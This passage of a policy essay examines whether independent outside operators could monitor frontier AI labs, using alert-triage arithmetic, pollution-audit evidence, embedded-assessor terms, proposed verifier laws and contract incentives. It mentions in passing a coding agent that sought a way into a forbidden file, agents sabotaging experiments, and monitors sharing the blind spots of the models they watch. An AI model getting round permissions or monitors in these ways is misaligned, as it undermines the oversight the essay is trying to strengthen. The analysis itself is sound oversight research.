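| After this stage | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
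| Second screen | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Analysts | 69–73 | 200–300 | 19–27% |

By the end, the monitor has missed 27 to 31 of the 100 harmful sessions, and most of the sessions it escalates are still harmless. If the first screen caught every harmful session, it would add only ten real alerts, whereas cutting its false-alarm rate by 90% would remove 90,000 false ones.

The workload after two screens is manageable. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert, so 1,081 alerts would take 180 to 360 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for 23 to 45 people. Security teams already handle similar volumes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports roughly 100 alerts a day at the median organisation and close to 1,000 at the largest, though it also cites reports of well over ten thousand and notes that no standard benchmark exists.

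But a second screen that dismisses 99% of false alarms is a generous assumption. The AI agent in *SIR-Bench* recognised 97.1% of real attacks, which is above the human range, but dismissed only 73.4% of false alarms. With that agent as the second screen, analysts would receive 87 real alerts and about 26,600 false ones, and would need at least 4,400 hours a day to read them all. The benchmark's false alarms may well be harder to dismiss than the average one that a first screen lets through. Even so, somebody has to find a way to dismiss very large numbers of false alarms, and knowing the client helps with that.

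### What the log leaves out

The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of alarms were false. When the researchers asked interviewees what they meant by "false", they learned that most of these alarms came from events that matched the rule exactly but had an innocent explanation. Security analysts call such an alarm a benign trigger. For example, one provider's client sold furniture listed on its website as a "drop table", which is also a command attackers use to delete data. Every sale set off an alarm, but the provider couldn't switch the rule off because a real attack would look the same.

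The log doesn't contain the fact that would settle the matter, so a better screen does not solve this problem. Another team spent some time investigating heavy traffic from a client to an unfamiliar company before learning that the client had just bought that company, which anyone in the client's finance department could have told them.

Yang and colleagues measured how common such cases are. They sorted 14.4 million alerts that the supercomputing centre's network monitoring raised between December 2020 and July 2022:

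- **Benign triggers:** 49%
- **Failed attacks:** 27%
- **Unexplained:** 24%
- **Successful attacks:** 0.01%

The last figure is weakly supported because it comes from only three attacks, and a single break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The share of benign triggers is more reliable. If anything, it is too low, because the researchers counted an alert as benign only when they had clear evidence.

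The researchers needed two of the centre's own analysts to get that evidence. The analysts went through the alerts with them category by category and checked some with users and administrators, but they still could not resolve almost a quarter of the alerts. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's defences and had never documented. An outside analyst could have studied that log for a long time without discovering this.

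Outside providers start at a disadvantage in detection, since they see only what the contract entitles them to see. One analyst at a provider complained that some clients' network diagrams were classified, so the people guarding those networks could never see the diagrams. A manager at an in-house centre, by contrast, described an analyst turning round to ask a colleague three feet away. But sitting close together doesn't always help. At another centre, run by an outside provider, somebody installed a new security tool without telling anyone, and analysts noticed a flood of unusual traffic. They asked the client's networking team, who sat right next to them, but the team couldn't explain it either.

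Some of this knowledge could go into a playbook, but perhaps not the most useful part. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. The sample is small, but if experienced analysts can't explain how they know an alarm is harmless, they can't write it down for a contractor.

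In the worked example, this knowledge would help more than any likely improvement in the screens. Suppose analysts who know the place well, and can ask about what they don't know, keep 95% of the real alerts and dismiss 95% of the false ones. They would escalate 77 real alerts and 50 false ones, so about three in five escalated alerts would be real, compared with one in four or five at the typical rates. The 95% figures are invented, but an outside operator would have to close a gap of this kind.

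### From company networks to AI models

Most companies that outsource security monitoring do so because they lack skilled staff or can't cover the nights. A frontier lab employs the people who trained the model, who know how the last version misbehaved and what they changed in response. It can also afford a night shift. In March 2026, OpenAI's system already brought serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The two clearest advantages of managed security, expertise and round-the-clock coverage, would therefore be worth much less to a lab than to a manufacturer with a small IT department.

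Security providers also benefit because attackers use the same tools on many victims. A rule that catches a piece of ransomware at a bank will also catch it at a hospital, which is why Fox-IT could buy thousands of rules. No comparable market exists for rules that catch misbehaving models. It isn't clear how closely one lab's model faults resemble another's, which also affects whether labs could usefully share a monitor. Fox-IT's experience suggests that an operator would do better to write its own rules for each lab than to rely on general ones. That is partly encouraging, since Fox-IT was an outsider and its own rules were better than those it bought. But it wrote them over more than a decade, for threats that often stayed the same. Vermeer and colleagues found that only about 23% of rules ever changed in what they detected while they were in use.

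Labs replace their models far more often than that. A new model may make more tool calls than the old one, work for longer without supervision or write its reasoning in a different style, so that the old picture of normal behaviour no longer fits. For a monitor, each release is like the unannounced security tool, but it affects the whole network. An operator that learned about a new model on the day of its release would spend the first weeks, which may well be the riskiest, working out what was normal. A lab could prevent this by giving the operator early access, but that would mean revealing unreleased work.

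Labs also trigger many benign alerts themselves. Their staff attack their models on purpose, run simulated incidents and ask agents to test the limits of their permissions, and the logs of this work can look just like misbehaviour. The supercomputing centre had the same problem on a smaller scale, with nearly a fifth of its alerts in the later period coming from testers it had hired or from their scanners. The engineer whose coding agent looked for a way into a forbidden file may have been running such a test. A colleague could find out in a minute, while an outside analyst would have to ask the lab and wait for an answer.

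The outsider's disadvantage is probably much smaller when the problem is misuse by the public. If a customer asks a string of questions about a dangerous pathogen, the reviewer needs to know whether the customer is a vaccine researcher, a student or someone planning harm. The lab's staff often don't know either, and they can't find out by asking a colleague. With the same account records, a good outside analyst could plausibly judge the case as well as they could. An analyst who had spent years tracking criminal or state-backed hackers might also recognise a group that the lab had never encountered. Nobody has tested this on a lab's real traffic, but security providers already do similar work well.

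Outsiders would probably detect least when monitoring a lab's internal use of its models, at least until they had spent a long time learning how the lab works. Judging internal use depends almost entirely on knowing who has permission to do what, and why. This complicates the case for handing monitoring over, because internal use is also where labs have the most reason to ignore problems and where outsiders are therefore most needed.

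Outsiders have the advantage of not sharing the lab's assumptions. Charnock and colleagues report that outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in a lab's monitoring that the lab had missed. This is good evidence that outsiders can be skilled enough, but weaker evidence that they would do well as operators, because a reviewer succeeds by finding a single serious weakness, while an operator has to make the right decision about a thousand alerts every day, most of them dull.

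An operator that lacks context can avoid missing things by asking the lab. At the typical rates in the worked example, it would send the lab's staff 270 to 370 cases a day, most of them harmless, so the lab would still do much of the triage. The lab would also supply the fact that decides each case. If the operator asks whether an engineer had permission to test a file and the lab says yes, the operator will usually have to take the lab's word and close the alert.

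## Whether an operator can be independent of the lab

The third premise is that outsiders can be free of the lab's control. An operator that has to ask the lab about hundreds of cases a day can still do honest work, as long as the lab can't punish it for asking. But a lab annoyed by an operator's findings could end the contract and hire someone more agreeable. It could reject the operator's staff, refuse to hand over logs, or strike passages from a report. It could offer the best analysts jobs, or buy the whole firm. If the operator's software runs on the lab's own models, the lab could cut off access to them.

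An operator's independence from the lab depends on terms that an outsider can check: who selects, pays and can dismiss the operator, who approves its staff, who controls its access and its publications, what personal and career ties its people have with the lab, and whose models it uses. An operator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. The best experimental evidence is about selection and payment and comes from factories in India.

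### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They moved a random half of 473 factories to a different system and left the rest with the old one.

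Factories in the new system no longer chose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The true figure was 59%, so auditors had wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 factories. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement errors would not produce. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

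Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. They clearly knew how to take an accurate reading, so the fault lay mainly in the arrangement. This matters for AI because much of the argument about labs' outside evaluators has been about whether particular people are trustworthy, while in Gujarat the same people's trustworthiness depended on who had hired them.

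The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Labs could pay into a common fund, which would pay each operator a fee that didn't depend on what it found or on whether the lab was satisfied. Back-checks would also work, with some changes. A second team could reread a random sample of the sessions that the operator had cleared. This would be easier than rechecking a chimney, because a log doesn't change, while emissions vary from day to day. But a particulate reading can be compared with a legal limit, whereas two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an agent that looked for a way around a file permission had done anything wrong.

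Random assignment fits monitoring worst. It suits a job that many auditors can do at short notice. Few organisations could monitor a frontier lab today, and each would need a long time to learn what is normal there. Drawing a new operator every year would lose that knowledge. Instead, a body other than the lab could appoint an operator for, say, five years, during which the lab could not dismiss it. This would keep what was probably the main benefit of random assignment, that auditors did not have to please the factory to get their next job.

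Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator with power over the factories. Without someone who has similar power over an AI lab, more truthful reports about the lab might not improve its behaviour.

### What the labs promised, and what they agreed to

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to admit outside evaluators, giving METR as an example and citing as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access," as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

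Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord requires less than the two chief executives had promised, since a company could keep that pledge by giving one evaluator a narrow task. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He thought the programme plausibly satisfied the accord but fell short of the promise.

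The two labs have let in only assessors, not operators, but the terms show how much control labs have been willing to give up. OpenAI has let in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the computations inside models). Anthropic has let in METR, Accenture (a consultancy) and SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risks). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists its terms in the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its own, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) covers METR's terms at Anthropic. In the table, a dash marks a term that remains unclear.

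| Assessor | Payment | Access | Staff and conflicts of interest | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None, but free use of models | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six METR employees on site; no equity in Anthropic | METR publishes; Anthropic can't veto findings but can redact set categories, and decides what falls into them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | – | No equity in Anthropic | – |
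| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic funds the work | Comparable to an employee's | Accenture is a large customer of Anthropic | No standard yet for how to report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | – | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, for four months | Team of six; cooling-off rules | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
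| METR at OpenAI | None | Samples and monitoring records from one large training run | Cooling-off rules | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | OpenAI approves each person; cooling-off rules | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Models' internal computations, to monitor and debug training | Cooling-off rules | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

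Cooling-off rules usually make people wait before moving between a company and the organisation that checks it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include these rules and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

### Selection and payment

In every row of the table the lab chose its assessor, just as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system. Those factories also paid their auditors, whereas at least two of the non-profits refuse to take labs' money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its page *About METR* adds that it is funded by donations and declines any from employees of frontier AI companies.

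An operator could hardly work for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's largest project at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. The worked example of a hundred million daily sessions needed 23 to 45 analysts every day, so the operator would use that much labour about every week. Donors might pay for that at one lab for a while, but probably not at every lab indefinitely.

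Accenture's work is large enough to need a budget. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for it directly and said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither yet exists. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its reliance on that product for its own work is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators be independent of the company they evaluate.

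Accenture would be less financially dependent on Anthropic than a small non-profit would. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year. Even if it received the whole $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue, and Accenture could afford to lose it. But Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership, and Anthropic may well be the most important client for Faculty's managers. An operator's contract would therefore need to address the incentives of the people whose bonuses depend on the account, however large the parent company is.

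Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. Paying operators from a central fund would be a big improvement on having labs pay them directly. But it would not be enough if labs still chose their operators, because a lab could pick one with a reputation for being easy to work with.

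### Access and staff

Transluce can ask for more access as its work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Anthropic could likewise turn down individual requests from METR, although *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received better access than it had expected. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which puts some pressure on OpenAI to be generous. Publishing refusals works for an assessor that makes a few dozen requests, but an operator depends on a constant supply of logs, and a lab that controlled the supply could leave out an entire project without refusing any request.

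Critics thought that even the assessors had too little access. Mowshowitz reports that former safety researchers at OpenAI found the conditions unacceptable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

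OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a pilot, but the approved list is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out whether a lab ignores its alerts. The best source would often be a reviewer who saw an alert ignored, and that person is unlikely to come forward if OpenAI must be told about the conversation first. The list would hinder an operator less than an assessor, because the operator would see the alerts itself. The operator would still need to ask employees what they had permission to do, and it would learn more if they could answer without a manager listening.

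OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet outsiders before giving them access to valuable secrets, but the same power would let a lab exclude a known critic and cite security as the reason. A contract could reduce this risk by having an outside body do the vetting, or by requiring the lab to explain each refusal to such a body.

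### Who decides what the public reads

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 is the fullest test so far of an assessor's right to publish. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

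METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR could share this conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that might help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

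The access did let METR correct a public claim by Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR worked out from the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

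An earlier report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, suggests that Anthropic doesn't redact everything it dislikes. The report covered the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Misaligned agents are at least as embarrassing as fast research, so the difference in redactions fits Anthropic's explanation that it was protecting commercial secrets. Two reports on different subjects can't settle the matter, but they suggest that labs redact trade secrets more heavily than bad news.

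This is only partly reassuring for an operator, because when a lab uses its models internally, the same logs contain both the bad news and the trade secrets. If an agent sabotaged a training experiment, a full account of what it did would have to describe the experiment. The lab could legitimately cut nearly everything except the operator's verdict, and the public could not tell a good operator from one that was covering for its client. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues more broadly that the evidence should be open because the science of losing control of AI is too immature for the public to depend on experts' opaque judgements.

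OpenAI's agreements deal with some of this. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company's managers will read them. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will then know that something was left out but not what it was.

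OpenAI also asks assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers routinely give software companies this time, because publishing a weakness early helps attackers. A delay makes less sense when an operator reports that a model has already done something harmful, because other victims may need to know quickly.

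The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An operator bound by the same rule could report on products that customers and journalists can already examine, but not on the models that nobody else outside the lab can see.

### Friends, donors and former colleagues

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a case against METR's independence shortly after Amodei's pledge. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with similar ties to a client would probably have to turn that client down.

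Gyges then examines METR's funding. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, and these could be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges admits being unable to prove that anyone arranged for the RAND money to reach METR, and such a long chain would be a weak means of control. The free tokens are a more direct tie, because Anthropic could stop supplying them at any time.

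Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could check a company with thousands of employees. Gyges rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

METR has twice published criticism of Anthropic that an assessor captured by its friends would probably have kept to itself. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and badly framed to show much. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for early warning.

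This is good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, and it counts against the claim that METR's social ties make it useless. But neither criticism required Anthropic to stop doing anything. An operator would sometimes have to tell friends to halt their project immediately, and METR's reviews are little evidence of how well anyone would handle that. Gyges proposes that METR pay an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. That would be cheap, and it would suit an operator even better than an assessor, since an operator would have many more staff and most readers would know none of them.

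Career ties may matter more than friendships, because they affect people who have never met anyone at the lab. An analyst who hopes to work at OpenAI in two years has a reason not to make enemies there. Cooling-off rules help by making the analyst wait before joining a lab. But they also make the operator's jobs less attractive to the skilled people it needs, and labs can pay those people far more than non-profits can.

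Goodfire's case raises the same issue for a whole firm. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Mowshowitz reasonably takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, though he also thinks the embedded work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. But an operator's owners could later decide to sell, and an operator hoping for such an offer would be reluctant to pause the potential buyer's best model. Cooling-off rules for individuals don't cover the sale of a firm, but the operator's contract could bar the lab from buying it for several years after the contract ends.

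Apollo has a different kind of commercial interest, because it will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers and also sells its own monitor, Watcher. If it finds OpenAI's monitoring weak, OpenAI might want to buy a better monitor, but if its assessment is too harsh, OpenAI might not buy one from Apollo. These incentives conflict and may have no effect. Apollo has at least published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which gives readers some standard to hold it to.

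### Monitoring a lab with its own models

Any operator would need language models to read logs, and the models that best understand a frontier lab's agents may well be that lab's own. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. This saved METR a great deal of money, but it made an outside check on Anthropic partly dependent on Anthropic's product.

An operator that buys its monitoring model from the lab has a supplier that can raise prices, withdraw the model or see the operator's queries. The lab could work out from those queries which sessions had raised suspicion before anyone reported them. Even if the lab behaved perfectly, a monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches may share their blind spots and miss sessions that another model would have flagged. OpenAI had this problem with its own monitor in March, and hiring an outside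 firm that used the same model would not have fixed it.

The operator could rent a model from a different lab, but it would then be sending one lab's private logs to a competitor. It could avoid both relying on the monitored lab's model and sharing the logs by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, if that model were good enough. As a compromise, it could use the lab's model for most of the reading, check a random sample with a different one, and look closely wherever the two disagreed. It could also insist on a fixed version of the lab's model, running where the lab couldn't read the queries. Reliance on the lab's model is probably the easiest barrier to independence to remove with money and engineering.

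### Licensed verifiers, and who picks them

A lab is unlikely to give up the right to choose and dismiss its operator unless the law requires it to. Several American proposals would use legislation, but most would still let the lab choose. Under these proposals, the state would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to compete to certify AI developers against those outcomes. These organisations would assess developers but would not run the monitoring themselves.

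Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". In her version, developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds to account. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a related scheme he calls "private governance", and Fathom, a non-profit, has turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the labs do and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their standards.

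AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has also published, objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier with high standards could then lose business to one with lower standards. The essay finds this flaw in bills and laws that differ in other ways:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers.
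- **California's SB 813**, which failed this session, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body.
- **Connecticut's AI law** sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

The dispute is over what verifiers would compete for. If labs choose the verifiers, the verifiers will compete to please them, and only the threat of losing their licence will discourage this. Hadfield's scheme relies heavily on that threat. Gujarat's experience suggests that it is weak unless someone also checks the verifiers' work, because otherwise the government won't know which licences to revoke. The regulator in Gujarat had also certified the auditors, and they still passed most of the factories that were over the limit.

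LawAI's remedy is to require developers to buy liability insurance. The lab would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose money when something went wrong. An insurer could require outside monitoring as a condition of cover and pick the operator itself. Insurance works best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Nobody has good figures on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a large enough one would cost more than any insurer could pay, so the insurer would have little reason to care about damage beyond its limit.

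A simpler fix would keep licensing and competition but have verifiers compete for appointment by a public agency and be paid from a levy on all the labs. The agency might choose badly or favour firms with political connections, but it would have no product to protect. The same law could cover operators by fixing their term, limiting the grounds on which a lab may reject their staff, and giving someone other than the lab the final decision on redactions. Labs could agree to many of these terms by contract today, but a lab that disliked its operator could wait for the contract to expire and go back to monitoring itself unless the law required it to have an operator.

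## What the operator itself stands to gain or lose

An operator that no lab can dismiss still has wages to pay, a reputation to protect and perhaps owners who want a profit. The fourth premise is that these interests lead the operator to monitor well. Economists have studied the same problem in cybersecurity, where clients can hardly see the quality of the protection they buy.

### Hidden effort

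Suppose two operators each send a lab 300 cases a day. One reads every flagged session to the end and rewrites its detection rules whenever the lab releases a model. The other skims them, uses a cheaper model for its second screen and keeps last year's rules. On most days the lab couldn't tell the two apart, because serious incidents are rare and a missed one doesn't appear in any report. The lab might even prefer the careless operator because it would ask fewer awkward questions.

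Ding and Yurcik show in *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* that a constant fee would be the best contract if a client could see how hard its security provider worked. If the client can't see this, a constant fee lets the provider keep whatever it saves by working less, a problem economists call moral hazard. Ding and Yurcik therefore recommend pay that depends on performance in each period.

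An operator's performance is hard to judge when the event that matters happens once in several years. A contract could reward things that happen daily, such as fast replies, but an operator can reply quickly without reading carefully. ITPro's *Why the MSSP model is broken, and how to fix it*, an opinion piece about security providers, advises them to "resist the urge to manipulate metrics", which suggests that some do manipulate them.

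### How large a penalty would have to be

A contract could instead punish the operator when a missed incident comes to light. Suppose careful monitoring costs the operator $10 million a year more than careless monitoring, and there is a 20% chance of a serious incident in any year. Suppose also that careful monitoring raises the chance of detecting an incident from 50% to 90%, and that half of all missed incidents eventually become known.

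Care then lowers the yearly chance of a known miss by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.04. For care to pay, 0.04 times the penalty must be at least $10 million, so the penalty must be at least $250 million. At exactly that figure, the operator has no financial reason to prefer either course:

| Per year | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of care | $0 | $10 million |
| Chance of a known miss | 5% | 1% |
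| Expected penalty | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |

Security contracts fall far short of this. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the terms of eight large providers and found that most refund a small part of the fee after a failure. Dell SecureWorks, for example, refunded a thirtieth of the monthly charge for several services. Many providers also cap their total liability at twelve months' revenue from the service.

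If an AI lab paid its operator $30 million a year, a penalty of a thirtieth of the monthly charge would be about $83,000. Multiplying that by 0.04 gives about $3,300, which is how much the operator would have reason to spend each year on extra care. A penalty of a full year's fee would justify spending $1.2 million, but the extra care costs $10 million.

Failing to raise the alarm may also cost a provider less than many other failures. Loeb & Loeb's *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* (2024) explains that, under the traditional approach, a provider that fails to monitor properly breaches its service obligations, not its data security obligations. A lower cap on damages then applies, and the client can't claim for indirect losses.

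A larger sum in the contract would not help much if the operator couldn't pay it. A firm with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million, however much it owes under a contract or after a lawsuit. For a non-profit like METR, $250 million would be 25 times the $10 million RAND grant that Gyges traced. Accenture could pay, since the sum is less than 0.4% of its yearly revenue, but it would have to agree to much harsher terms than are usual in the industry.

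Losing future business is also a penalty. But at a 10% discount rate, $250 million is equivalent to losing $25 million of profit every year indefinitely, and an operator with a $30 million fee is unlikely to make that much. A careless operator would also be hard to identify quickly from its record, because it would complete a five-year contract without a known miss about 77% of the time, compared with 95% for a careful one.

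The $250 million figure is based on invented inputs, and it would be lower if carelessness were easier to discover. If every miss became known, $125 million would be enough. Planted tests, which are staged incidents inserted without warning, could reduce the amount much further by giving a careless operator more chances to fail visibly.

A lab that monitors itself faces the same calculation, except that its penalty is whatever it loses when the public learns that it missed an incident. A frontier lab could lose $250 million and survive. It may therefore have a stronger reason than a small firm it hires to look carefully for incidents that are likely to become public, even if it has more reason to ignore what it finds.

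### Reporting everything to avoid blame

A penalty large enough to make an operator careful would also make it afraid to dismiss anything. In the example, failing to report a real incident costs the operator $125 million on average, because half of all misses are discovered. If reporting a session costs $50 of an analyst's time, the operator saves money on average by reporting any session with more than a 1 in 2.5 million chance of being a serious incident. An analyst who was 99.99% sure that a session was harmless would still save the operator an expected $12,500 by reporting it, and the lab would have to read the report.

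*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem in banks, which must report customers they suspect of money laundering. In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receive an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank only if it proves laundering that the bank failed to report. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that look less and less suspicious. In the extreme case, it reports all of them, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

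Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of the uninformative reports they file. Neither fits the AI example well. A lower penalty would make careless monitoring profitable again. To deter reports with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being serious, the fee would have to be about $12,500, so an operator sending 300 reports a day would owe nearly $4 million daily.

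His model assumes that a report carries very little information and that nobody can later check what the bank knew. An AI operator could attach the log and its estimate of the danger to each report, and the lab could read the worst cases first. Reviewers could also check whether about one in ten of the cases the operator rated 10% likely to be real turned out to be so. That would work for common problems, but an operator might see too few serious incidents for anyone to check its estimates for them.

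The evidence from banking is mixed. American financial institutions filed a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, about 8% more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). A senior official warned against "overwhelming the system with noise" in guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that receives the reports. But the reports are still useful. The IRS, the American tax agency, says 11.7% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 financial year began directly with a filing under the bank secrecy law.

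*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspecting banks can increase reporting without making the reports worse. Italian banks that regulators had inspected went on to file more reports than banks they had not, including more high-quality ones. This happened mainly when the inspection led to corrective action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. Because inspectors looked at how the banks monitored, they could correct a bank before it missed a famous case. For the same reason, regular inspection would probably suit an operator monitoring AI models better than one enormous penalty.

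### When the lab can skimp too

Good monitoring also takes effort from the client. In 2013, hackers stole more than 100 million customer records from the American retailer Target. Hui and colleagues recount that Target's security vendor, FireEye, had apparently detected the attack and alerted Target, which failed to act. A lab could likewise send incomplete logs, answer questions slowly, or leave a fault in its model because it expects the operator to catch the results.

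*Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013) studies contracts in which both the provider and the client can shirk. It assumes that each side chooses its effort privately, that both efforts make a breach less likely, and that everyone learns when a breach has happened. The usual contract requires the provider to reimburse the client for part of its loss.

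No refund from the operator to the lab can make both work as hard as they should. Suppose a missed incident costs the lab $100 million. If the operator refunds all of it, the lab loses nothing and has no financial reason to help. If the operator refunds nothing, the operator has no financial reason to work. If they split the loss evenly, each takes care as though the incident cost only $50 million. Both will take full care only if each stands to lose the whole $100 million, so the operator must pay its $100 million to somebody other than the lab.

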